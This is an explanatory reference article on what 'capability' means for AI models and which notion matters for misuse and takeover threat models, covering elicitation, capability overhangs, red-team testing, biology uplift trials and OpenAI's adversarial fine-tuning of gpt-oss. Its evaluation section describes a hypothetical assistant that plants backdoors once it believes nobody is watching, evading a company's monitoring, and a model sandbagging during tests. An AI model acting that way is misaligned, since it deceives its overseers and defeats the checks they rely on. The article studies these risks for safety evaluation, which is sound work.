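# Which Notion of AI Capability Matters for Which Threat Model

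## What "capability" can mean for an AI model

An AI model's capabilities are the things it can do, such as translating a contract, proving a theorem or finding a security flaw in a web browser. Developers and governments measure capabilities to decide whether to release a model, what safeguards to put around it and who may use it. The same model can fail a task for one user and complete it for a more skilled one, and it can have abilities that nobody has yet brought out. So "how capable is it?" has several correct answers, and which one matters depends on the harm someone is trying to prevent.

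A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps and with which resources. Three recur in the debate about advanced AI. In misuse, people use a model to do damage, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. In takeover, a misaligned system (one whose aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it) acts on its own to gain control that they cannot take back. In competition, developers and states race to build stronger systems, taking less care as they do.

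### Weights and what surrounds them

The leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does well on a huge body of text and tasks. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further, and copying the model means copying them.

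A model's weights produce output only when a person or program supplies an input, called the prompt. The prompt's wording matters, and a model often answers better when told to split a problem into steps than when given only the question. A scaffold is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, passes its output to tools such as a command line, feeds the results back in and keeps notes, so that the model can work on a task for hours instead of answering once. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting and scaffolding, changes the weights by training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks.

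Safeguards deliberately lower a model's performance. Some are built into the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others run outside the model, such as a classifier, which is a second model that reads the conversation and blocks it if the subject looks dangerous. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download and modify, can leave out the external safeguards.

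Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as careful prompting, access to tools, generating many answers and keeping the best, scaffolding, and having groups of copies criticise one another's work. Light fine-tuning is another elicitation technique.

### One formula, four notions

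A little notation, which is this reference's own, keeps the senses of "capability" apart. Let $w$ be a model's weights. Let $s$ be a setting: a task together with the conditions under which the model attempts it, including any safeguards. Let $m$ be a method of elicitation, and $S(w, m, s)$ the average score that the model reaches with that method in that setting. Then, for a set $M$ of permitted methods,

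$$C(w, M, s) = \max_{m \in M} S(w, m, s).$$

Capability is the best score that any permitted method can get from given weights in a given setting. Fine-tuning counts as a method even though it changes the weights, in which case $w$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning. The set $M$ of permitted methods needs a limit on the resources each method can use. Otherwise, a method could discard the weights and train a better model from scratch, and every model would count as equally capable.

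Trying many times is also a method, and including it in $M$ can change what counts as a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success, under a fixed computation budget, exceeds a set threshold. The threshold excludes lucky guesses. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries would fall short of any demanding threshold. But with a thousand independent tries and a program that recognises a correct answer, the same model will produce one about 63% of the time, since $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. Whether the model "can" solve the problem therefore depends on whether the user has such a program and can pay for the tries.

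Filling in the formula differently gives four notions of capability, which differ only in who elicits the capability, with what budget and in what setting.

| Notion | Who elicits | Budget | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | Anyone, including with methods that nobody has found yet | Small relative to the original training | The task itself, with no outside safeguards |
| Elicited capability | Everyone who has tried so far | Whatever they spent | The conditions of their attempts |
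| Usable capability | One particular actor | That actor's skill, money and time | The model as that actor can get it, safeguards included |
| Self-elicited capability | The system itself, or copies of it, without human help | The computing power and tools within its reach | Wherever the system is running |

Latent capability is the best performance that the weights allow under some method, known or unknown, that uses few resources. The limit on resources is a choice, and a claim about latent capability is vague until someone states that limit. Nobody can observe latent capability directly. Elicited capability is the best performance on record so far, and it rises when someone finds a better method, even if the weights stay the same.

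Elicited capability cannot exceed latent capability for the same task, conditions and budget, because the methods people have tried are among those that count toward latent capability. An overhang is a gap between the two that is large enough to close suddenly.

Usable capability varies from person to person. The AI Security Institute says it depends on technical skill at elicitation, enough knowledge of the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and enough computing power for the more demanding methods. For most people it is well below elicited capability, though a gifted outsider may be able to do better than anyone has so far. Self-elicited capability can also fall above or below elicited capability, because a system may be better or worse than its testers at getting good work out of a model like itself.

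### One model sold as two

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the technical documentation and found no difference except Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

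Both have the same weights $w$, but they differ in the setting $s$ and in who can access that setting. One set of weights therefore has at least two usable capabilities, one for the public and one for vetted organisations.

How far apart they are depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which also shared their weights, gives the fullest description of the mechanism. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and flags any request that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier then examines the flagged requests, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. The classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8.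 Anthropic concluded that Fable gave its users no advantage over the older model on such tasks.

The same weights performed very differently with the safeguards off. In one test, Mythos 5.1 was given a collection of known Firefox crashes and asked to turn one into a working attack that could read and copy a secret file. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials.

Outside the guarded subjects, the two products are nearly the same. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the safeguards sometimes affect unrelated work too. The blogger paddo, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), pointed out that in Anthropic's own results for the 5.1 pair, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards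 interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks.

Usable capability can also change suddenly without any training. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, though they still blocked work in virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Biologists who had been getting answers from an older model now got them from Fable 5.

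Mythos's scores still measure what Anthropic's testers elicited with the methods they used, not the model's latent capability. Removing safeguards takes away one obstacle to using what the model can do, and a better scaffold or some fine-tuning might raise the scores again.

### What a test result bounds

People who test models for danger usually want assurance that a model will do no more than a stated amount of harm. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden flaws that let an intruder in later) that a model plants in a company's code each month.

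Such an evaluation has four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of risk, then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one. Here the proxy is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past the company's monitoring. In the third step, elicitation, a red team (people playing the attacker) pushes the model to its best performance on the proxy. Finally, the developer extrapolates from the proxy to the real deployment, with a margin for error.

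Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. The first, human-bounding elicitation, sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could get from the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A red team plays the adversary, and the bound holds if the team is at least as good at elicitation as the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors are probably better at it than any lone terrorist, and they can also read about new techniques as researchers publish them. But no red team can match the entire machine-learning research community, which will improve on today's methods over the years. Clymer therefore proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. This works only while the weights stay on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

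Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses a different concern, which doesn't require a human adversary. A deployed model receives inputs that no tester thought of, and some of them may trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing. For example, a programming assistant might behave well in every trial, then come across signs in real work that nobody is watching and start planting backdoors with a skill it had never shown. In the formula, $m$ now stands for the inputs that occur in deployment, which no one selects. To bound this risk, the developer needs a proxy for the model, prompted or fine-tuned to perform at least as dangerously as the real one might. Clymer considers the case with human adversaries fairly straightforward in principle, since it comes down to comparing labour and skill. The case without them is much harder to argue, partly because a model might sandbag (deliberately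 underperform).

The trouble with any ceiling is that a test measures a floor. Testers try some set of methods $T$, which is only part of the permitted set $M$, and the best score within a part cannot be higher than the best score within the whole:

$$\max_{m \in T} S(w, m, s) \;\le\; \max_{m \in M} S(w, m, s) = C(w, M, s).$$

Passing a test proves that the model can do the task in that setting, but failing proves only that the methods in $T$ did not work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that testers have no principled way to tell when they have found the best method. They cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave it a new scaffold and several attempts, it exploited all of them. They also point out that a model that narrowly fails each part of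 a dangerous task might learn the missing skill from material it reads during the task.

Small changes in the test method can also change how capable a model appears. In another test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had the model attack the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scored each attempt by how many of 16 stages the model completed. Without further prompting, the model averaged 11.80 stages. It averaged 12.61 when the testing software prompted it to keep trying each time it gave up early.

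Even as a lower bound on capability, a test result applies only to the setting tested. The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines an attack to one part of the program, and other defences. A 98% success rate there does not prove that the model could break into an ordinary user's browser. Barnett and Thiergart make the general point with the example of a model that answers 60% of a fixed set of cybersecurity questions correctly. The model can be expected to score similarly on more questions of the same kind, but real work differs from such questions, and the model may perform considerably better at it.

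Clymer's ceiling and this floor are compatible, because the ceiling comes from the score plus an argument that nobody and nothing in the deployment will find a better method than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such an argument could in principle succeed for human attackers. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or access to a version without safety training. But they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important routes to harm or eliciting too little capability. The argument depends on security as much as on the testers' skill, because attackers who steal the weights can fine-tune the model too.

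## How much performance can change while the weights stay fixed

The difference between latent and elicited capability matters because ordinary testing can fall short of a model's best performance. Researchers gauge this shortfall by looking at how much models improve after their original training ends. Techniques that improve a finished model, whether or not they change its weights, are called post-training enhancements.

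### A common unit for improvements

Ten extra points on a maths test are hard to compare with ten extra points on a programming test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts gains on different tests into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More training compute usually means higher scores, and an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is how much more of it would have produced the same improvement.

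Here is an invented example, in which the enhancement is a calculator.

1. Measure a model without the calculator. It took $C = 10^{24}$ operations to train and scores 50% on a maths test.
2. Measure it with the calculator. It scores 60%.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model without a calculator would need to score 60%. Suppose that in this family of models each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. Ten points then take $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, times as much compute.
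4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C \approx 3.2$.

The result depends heavily on the third step. If each tenfold increase added only 5 points, the same calculator would have a gain of $10^2 = 100$, even though it improved the model's score by the same amount. A very large gain can therefore mean that ordinary training barely helps with the task. This probably explains part of the largest gain in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which was over 3,900 for InstructGPT at following instructions. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human examples and ratings, had no gain on many other language tests. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further, arguing that training on human feedback, though important, can't really be quantified as efficiency.

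### What the methods add and what they cost

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements of the time into five types. The table gives an example of each, with their estimates.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
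| Prompting | Telling the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolds | LATS, an agent that writes and revises programs | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model rates 100 solutions and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data for fine-tuning | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

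Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Many of these figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain was equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase, but the comparison doesn't show how much more.

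Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The survey estimates that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. These figures exclude researchers' labour. A developer can also have a model produce its own training material. In one method, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the correct ones. This cost about 0.04% as much as the original training.

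Methods that need no fine-tuning tend to make each answer more expensive instead. A 200-fold increase in cost could rule out a method for a product with millions of customers, but someone with a single harmful question might not notice the increase, because one answer costs so little to begin with.

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates informative as a group. Most enhancements help with only some tasks, so a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with five times the compute. They also didn't know how gains combine. On maths tests, fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text had a gain of over 67, and adding a majority vote among many answers raised it to over 2,000, but other combinations may do much worse. Because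 a cheap enhancement might appear after a model's release, they proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the capability level considered dangerous.

Their figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built several of the methods into training, especially step-by-step reasoning, so adding them to a current model is unlikely to produce the same gains.

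### What reasoning models revealed

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI made it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its weights shift towards whatever earned a good score. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain by comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models they were probably built from. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with about nine times its training compute. Across all the models and tests, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning training probably increased training compute by less than 20%.

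Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could partly separate the effect of the reasoning training from that of the longer thinking. It estimated that the two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be the product of roughly threefold gains from each. But the estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The longer thinking also required the model to produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

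Extra computation per answer improves a model's performance much more after the right training. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, models with only modest enhancements, such as the original GPT-4, made poor use of it. OpenAI's graphs for o1 show scores on a mathematics competition rising from about 20% to about 80% as computation per answer grew a hundredfold. A tester who had let the original GPT-4 run for longer would have seen little improvement and might have concluded that the model had little untapped capability.

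Reinforcement learning has since grown from a small final step into a major expense. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training on that scale is no longer an inexpensive addition to a finished model.

### The dispute over the size of the overhang

The idea that released models have large untapped abilities is older than reasoning models. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that it had a "capability overhang" and that even OpenAI did not know the full extent of what the model could do (quoted in Willison, 2023).

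In autumn 2025 Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at the company Conjecture, made the general case in a post called *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. He argued that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release, and that they keep finding more in any model they study. But companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one, and far less research goes into getting more out of old models. Safety policies that set a red line, a capability level at which a company must stop or add protections, rely on tests to detect when a model reaches it. If there is an overhang, the model's untapped abilities may be far past the line by then. Alfour also thought that people underestimate the gap because they tend to treat what they don't know about as if it didn't exist.

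According to the most detailed reply, the gap had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning had by then elicited much of the easily reached performance, at least on the kinds of task used in training and at similar computation per answer. Spending vastly more on each answer, up to the level of human wages or beyond, might raise a model's abilities to those of one released 6 to 12 months later, but would be impractically expensive. The reply conceded that models might be under-elicited on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, though one could set a rough ceiling by assuming that a model could do as well on these as on the tasks it had trained on. It also conceded that a determined effort might get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem.

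Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others. He thought an hour spent learning to write better prompts still helped enormously. When another critic asked for a useful task that current models could do with better elicitation, he replied that failing to think of one proves little, because in three years people will know far more about using these models. The testers would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who works on it over the next two, five or ten years. Ordinary practice is far from that. According to its *Resources* page, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, designed its elicitation guidelines so that a small experienced team could follow them within about a month, and it warns that the result may still underestimate a model's capabilities.

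One commenter also objected to the ceiling proposed in the reply, arguing that present elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system and may well fail gradually. The gap would then widen as models improve, with no sudden sign that anything had changed. Another commenter noted that the amount a model currently spends per answer can be sensible even if it is far below the most that would help.

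Much of the argument was about scaffolds, the software around a model. Alfour cited the coding products Cursor and Claude Code as proof of how much a good scaffold can add. His critics cited SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, on which Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with only a command line and 74% with a better setup. They also cited METR (2024), which tried several agents on the raw pretrained GPT-4, its first public version and its June 2023 update. The critics said OpenAI's further training had improved results far more than METR's own efforts. But companies have worked hardest on programming. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, the model made many mistakes, many of which Anthropic attributed to missing tools and instructions.

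One critic suggested asking whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's if people fully elicited their capabilities. GPT-4o had a large overhang by that standard, since a modest amount of extra training on something like it produced o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress on several measures sped up around when reasoning models arrived. Both findings support Alfour's account of the past, but they fit the reply equally well, because reinforcement learning closed the gap.

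The evidence is thinner for the models released since the dispute. In Anthropic's Chrome test, prompting Mythos 5.1 to keep trying raised its average by only about 7%, as one would expect if easy gains were running out. But this was one simple method on one task that a program can score. The reply is more convincing for tasks of that kind than for messier work, where Alfour's worry still applies. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to check. About 10% of the tests in its 2025 study showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. We can't tell from those results whether the models lack the ability or nobody has yet found how to bring it out.

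How well a model is elicited may also depend on the budget. METR has published curves showing how long a task its agents can complete for a given amount of money. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the low-budget end of each curve comes from cutting off more expensive runs early. An agent that planned to finish near the end of its full budget looks worse than it would have if it had known about the lower limit, so he thought the curves probably understate what models can do on small budgets.

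### Eliciting an ability and teaching a new one

In all these estimates, some of the improvement may come from abilities the model learned during fine-tuning rather than hidden abilities it already had. Test scores alone cannot distinguish the two, because a model with an unelicited ability and a model without it may score the same as each other both before and after fine-tuning.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed to measure how much a model has to absorb on the way. Before each training example, one records the model's surprise at the correct answer, which is $\ell_i = -\log_2 p_i$ bits if the model gave that answer probability $p_i$. One then subtracts $L$, the finished model's average surprise on new examples, and adds up the differences over all $n$ examples:

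$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L).$$

The total, called the excess description length, is the amount of generally useful information that the model took in. Suppose two models start by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, so their surprise is 1 bit per question, and both eventually reduce it to 0.1 bits. One model's surprise drops after five examples, so it has absorbed $5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$ bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples and has absorbed about 4,500 bits. The first model probably had the ability already and only needed to find out what the questioner wanted. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. One example shows which kind of reply to give, but a model that must learn many separate facts or skills needs many examples.

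*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These results show how little information, and how few weight changes, it can take to bring out an ability a model already has. They do not measure how many abilities remain undiscovered, and the experimenters had to know which task to train for.

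The clear cases are the ends of a continuum. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) counts training as elicitation if it only makes a model more reliable at behaviours already within its reach, and as creation if it extends that reach. Both reinforcement learning and training on worked examples can do either, so the type of training doesn't determine which it is. But "within reach" has to mean within a limited number of tries. Otherwise nearly all training would count as elicitation, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

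A limit on compute draws the line between latent and new capabilities in a different place. One participant in the overhang dispute noted that xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the original training. Even if all that reinforcement learning only made Grok 4 more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, it took too much compute to count as bringing out a latent capability in the sense used here. Conversely, a few pages of instructions in a prompt may give a model a skill it lacked, using almost no compute. For someone judging whether a model is safe to release, that skill belongs with the latent ones, because anyone who has the pages can use it.

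## Misuse: what people can get out of a hosted or a downloadable model

Someone who wants to do harm with an AI model can send requests to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers, or download an open-weight model and run it on computers they own or rent. The notion of capability that matters for misuse depends on which kind of access the attacker has.

In the notation introduced earlier, the usable capability of an actor $a$ at time $t$ is

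$$U_a(t) = \max_{m \in M_a(t)} S\bigl(w, m, s_a(t)\bigr).$$

Here $M_a(t)$ is the set of methods that the actor knows and can afford, and $s_a(t)$ is the task and any safeguards the actor must get past. The developer of a hosted model controls much of this, because it sets the price, blocks some requests, closes accounts and can withdraw the model.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses that control. Safeguards outside the model drop out of $s_a(t)$ for everyone, and $M_a(t)$ tends to grow because published methods stay published and computing gets cheaper. $U_a(t)$ can therefore rise for years while the weights stay the same, and for a well-resourced actor it approaches the latent capability. The operator of a hosted model has to estimate what its users can do before the next test, but a developer whose weights are released or stolen has to estimate the most that anyone will extract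 for as long as copies exist.

### How a red team stands in for an attacker

A red team's best score is an upper bound on the attackers' score only if the team is at least as good at elicitation as the attackers. How much effort the team should put into elicitation therefore depends on which attackers it is meant to represent.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) compares twelve companies' safety policies. It reports that under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI aims for "the high end of expected elicitation" by people trying to misuse the model, and adjusts its tests to the access those people will have. Microsoft's policy ties the resources for elicitation to what attackers could muster. Under Meta's policy, testers should imitate competent, motivated adversaries, taking into account their money and their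 access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories.

Under such a rule, the same weights need different tests for different kinds of release. Testers who only write prompts, but do so with more skill and patience, are a fair substitute for outsiders who can only type questions into a chat window, but not for outsiders who can fine-tune the model.

A test has to match the attacker's other resources as well as their skill at elicitation. Zhang's taxonomy classifies attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money and time limit how often an attacker can try, and Zhang asks whether a test should allow 5 tries or 100. If a model succeeds on 2% of independent tries, an attacker who can recognise a success has about a 10% chance of getting one in 5 tries and an 87% chance in 100. A tester who chose the wrong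 one of these numbers would misestimate the attacker's chance of success by a factor of nine, even if they had measured the model's success rate per try correctly.

Red teams also tend to test one product at a time. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that attackers can combine several models to pool their abilities and get around the safeguards of each. No company's red team can plausibly match a national weapons programme. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

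Many policies describe the attacker in too little detail for an outsider to check whether the tests match. The AI company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute, whom a tester could imitate. Other companies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no actors at all. Policies are often just as vague about what result would be acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept.

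### What novices gained in trials

A skilled red team can set an upper limit on what novices could do, but it can't show how many novices would come close to it. That takes an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who have only the other available resources. Some of the most thorough trials are in biology, partly because models' test scores there became alarming early. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

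Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems that need only a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between using the leading models of mid-2025 and using the internet alone. The researchers randomly assigned another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, to one of the two conditions.

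*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial for physical work, run at the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading models (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

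| Study | Outcome | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy across the computer tasks | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Score on virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Hong and colleagues | Completed the core laboratory sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Hong and colleagues | Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

On the computer tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models. On virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts who had only the internet. In the laboratory, the models made no significant difference to the main outcome.

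But so few people finished in either group that the laboratory trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These results fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely for novices using models of that date.

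The computer study also measured how far usable capability can fall below elicited capability. Models alone often outscored novices using models. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models averaged 25%. Some novices may have used weaker models, but they also failed to get the best model's full value. Participants generally deferred to the models a good deal, but 83% also tried to verify answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying too little on the models may explain part of the gap.

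Safeguards seem to have hindered these novices little. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure is based on what participants wrote about their experience, so it can't show how the safeguards would have handled openly malicious requests. In the laboratory trial, the models' safety classifiers were off, so the result reflects the novices' own limits and the models' mistakes. A service with safeguards on would probably have helped them less.

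Researchers disagree about what held the novices back in the laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that people untrained in biology more often lack skill than knowledge. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits that view, because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

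*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, attributes more of the novices' failures to the models than the original analysis did. One task began with choosing the right materials, which needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. On that count, the success rate for the hands-on step could have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The chat transcripts showed that the models had frequently given wrong advice.

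The trial's result from 2025 is weak reassurance about the models of late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. If a model answers well even when asked clumsily, a novice's usable capability rises towards the elicited capability without the novice learning anything.

Results from novices are weak evidence about people with training, because a novice may be unable to spot a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, while an expert can do both. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the Active Site trial, urges researchers to start piloting trials of how much AI helps experts,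 although these will be much harder to run. It also recommends repeating trials about every six months, because long studies don't fit companies' release schedules.

Benchmarks are quicker, but they have their own weaknesses. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks on existing biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary lab work.

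Even a well-measured uplift isn't a direct measure of risk. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attack also requires a willing attacker, materials and a way to avoid detection, and the trial tested none of these.

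### What OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss measured

Developers of open-weight models have often assessed the risk of misuse by reporting how often a model refuses harmful requests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that the open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of them. That figure applies only to the model as published, so it can't be used to predict what the model will do after an attacker has retrained it.

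OpenAI attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a compute budget of at least $1 million. This adversary could not have trained such a model from scratch but could afford a lot of further training.

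The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and scores on general tests stayed about as high. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles, with access to a command line. It trained both with the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

In biology, the retrained model improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could use the browser. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the others. On four SecureBio tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 (a Chinese open-weight model) with browsing.

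The hacking version barely improved. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and without hints the model completed none of the simulated attacks on a network. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many tries, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably could not.

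OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss was roughly that, even after a determined attack, the model was no more capable overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to fall below its "High" threshold. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI also argued that attackers would gain little from one more open-weight model, because others already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The Active Site trial gives OpenAI's argument some outside support, since participants could use o3 without safety classifiers and still gained little on the main outcome.

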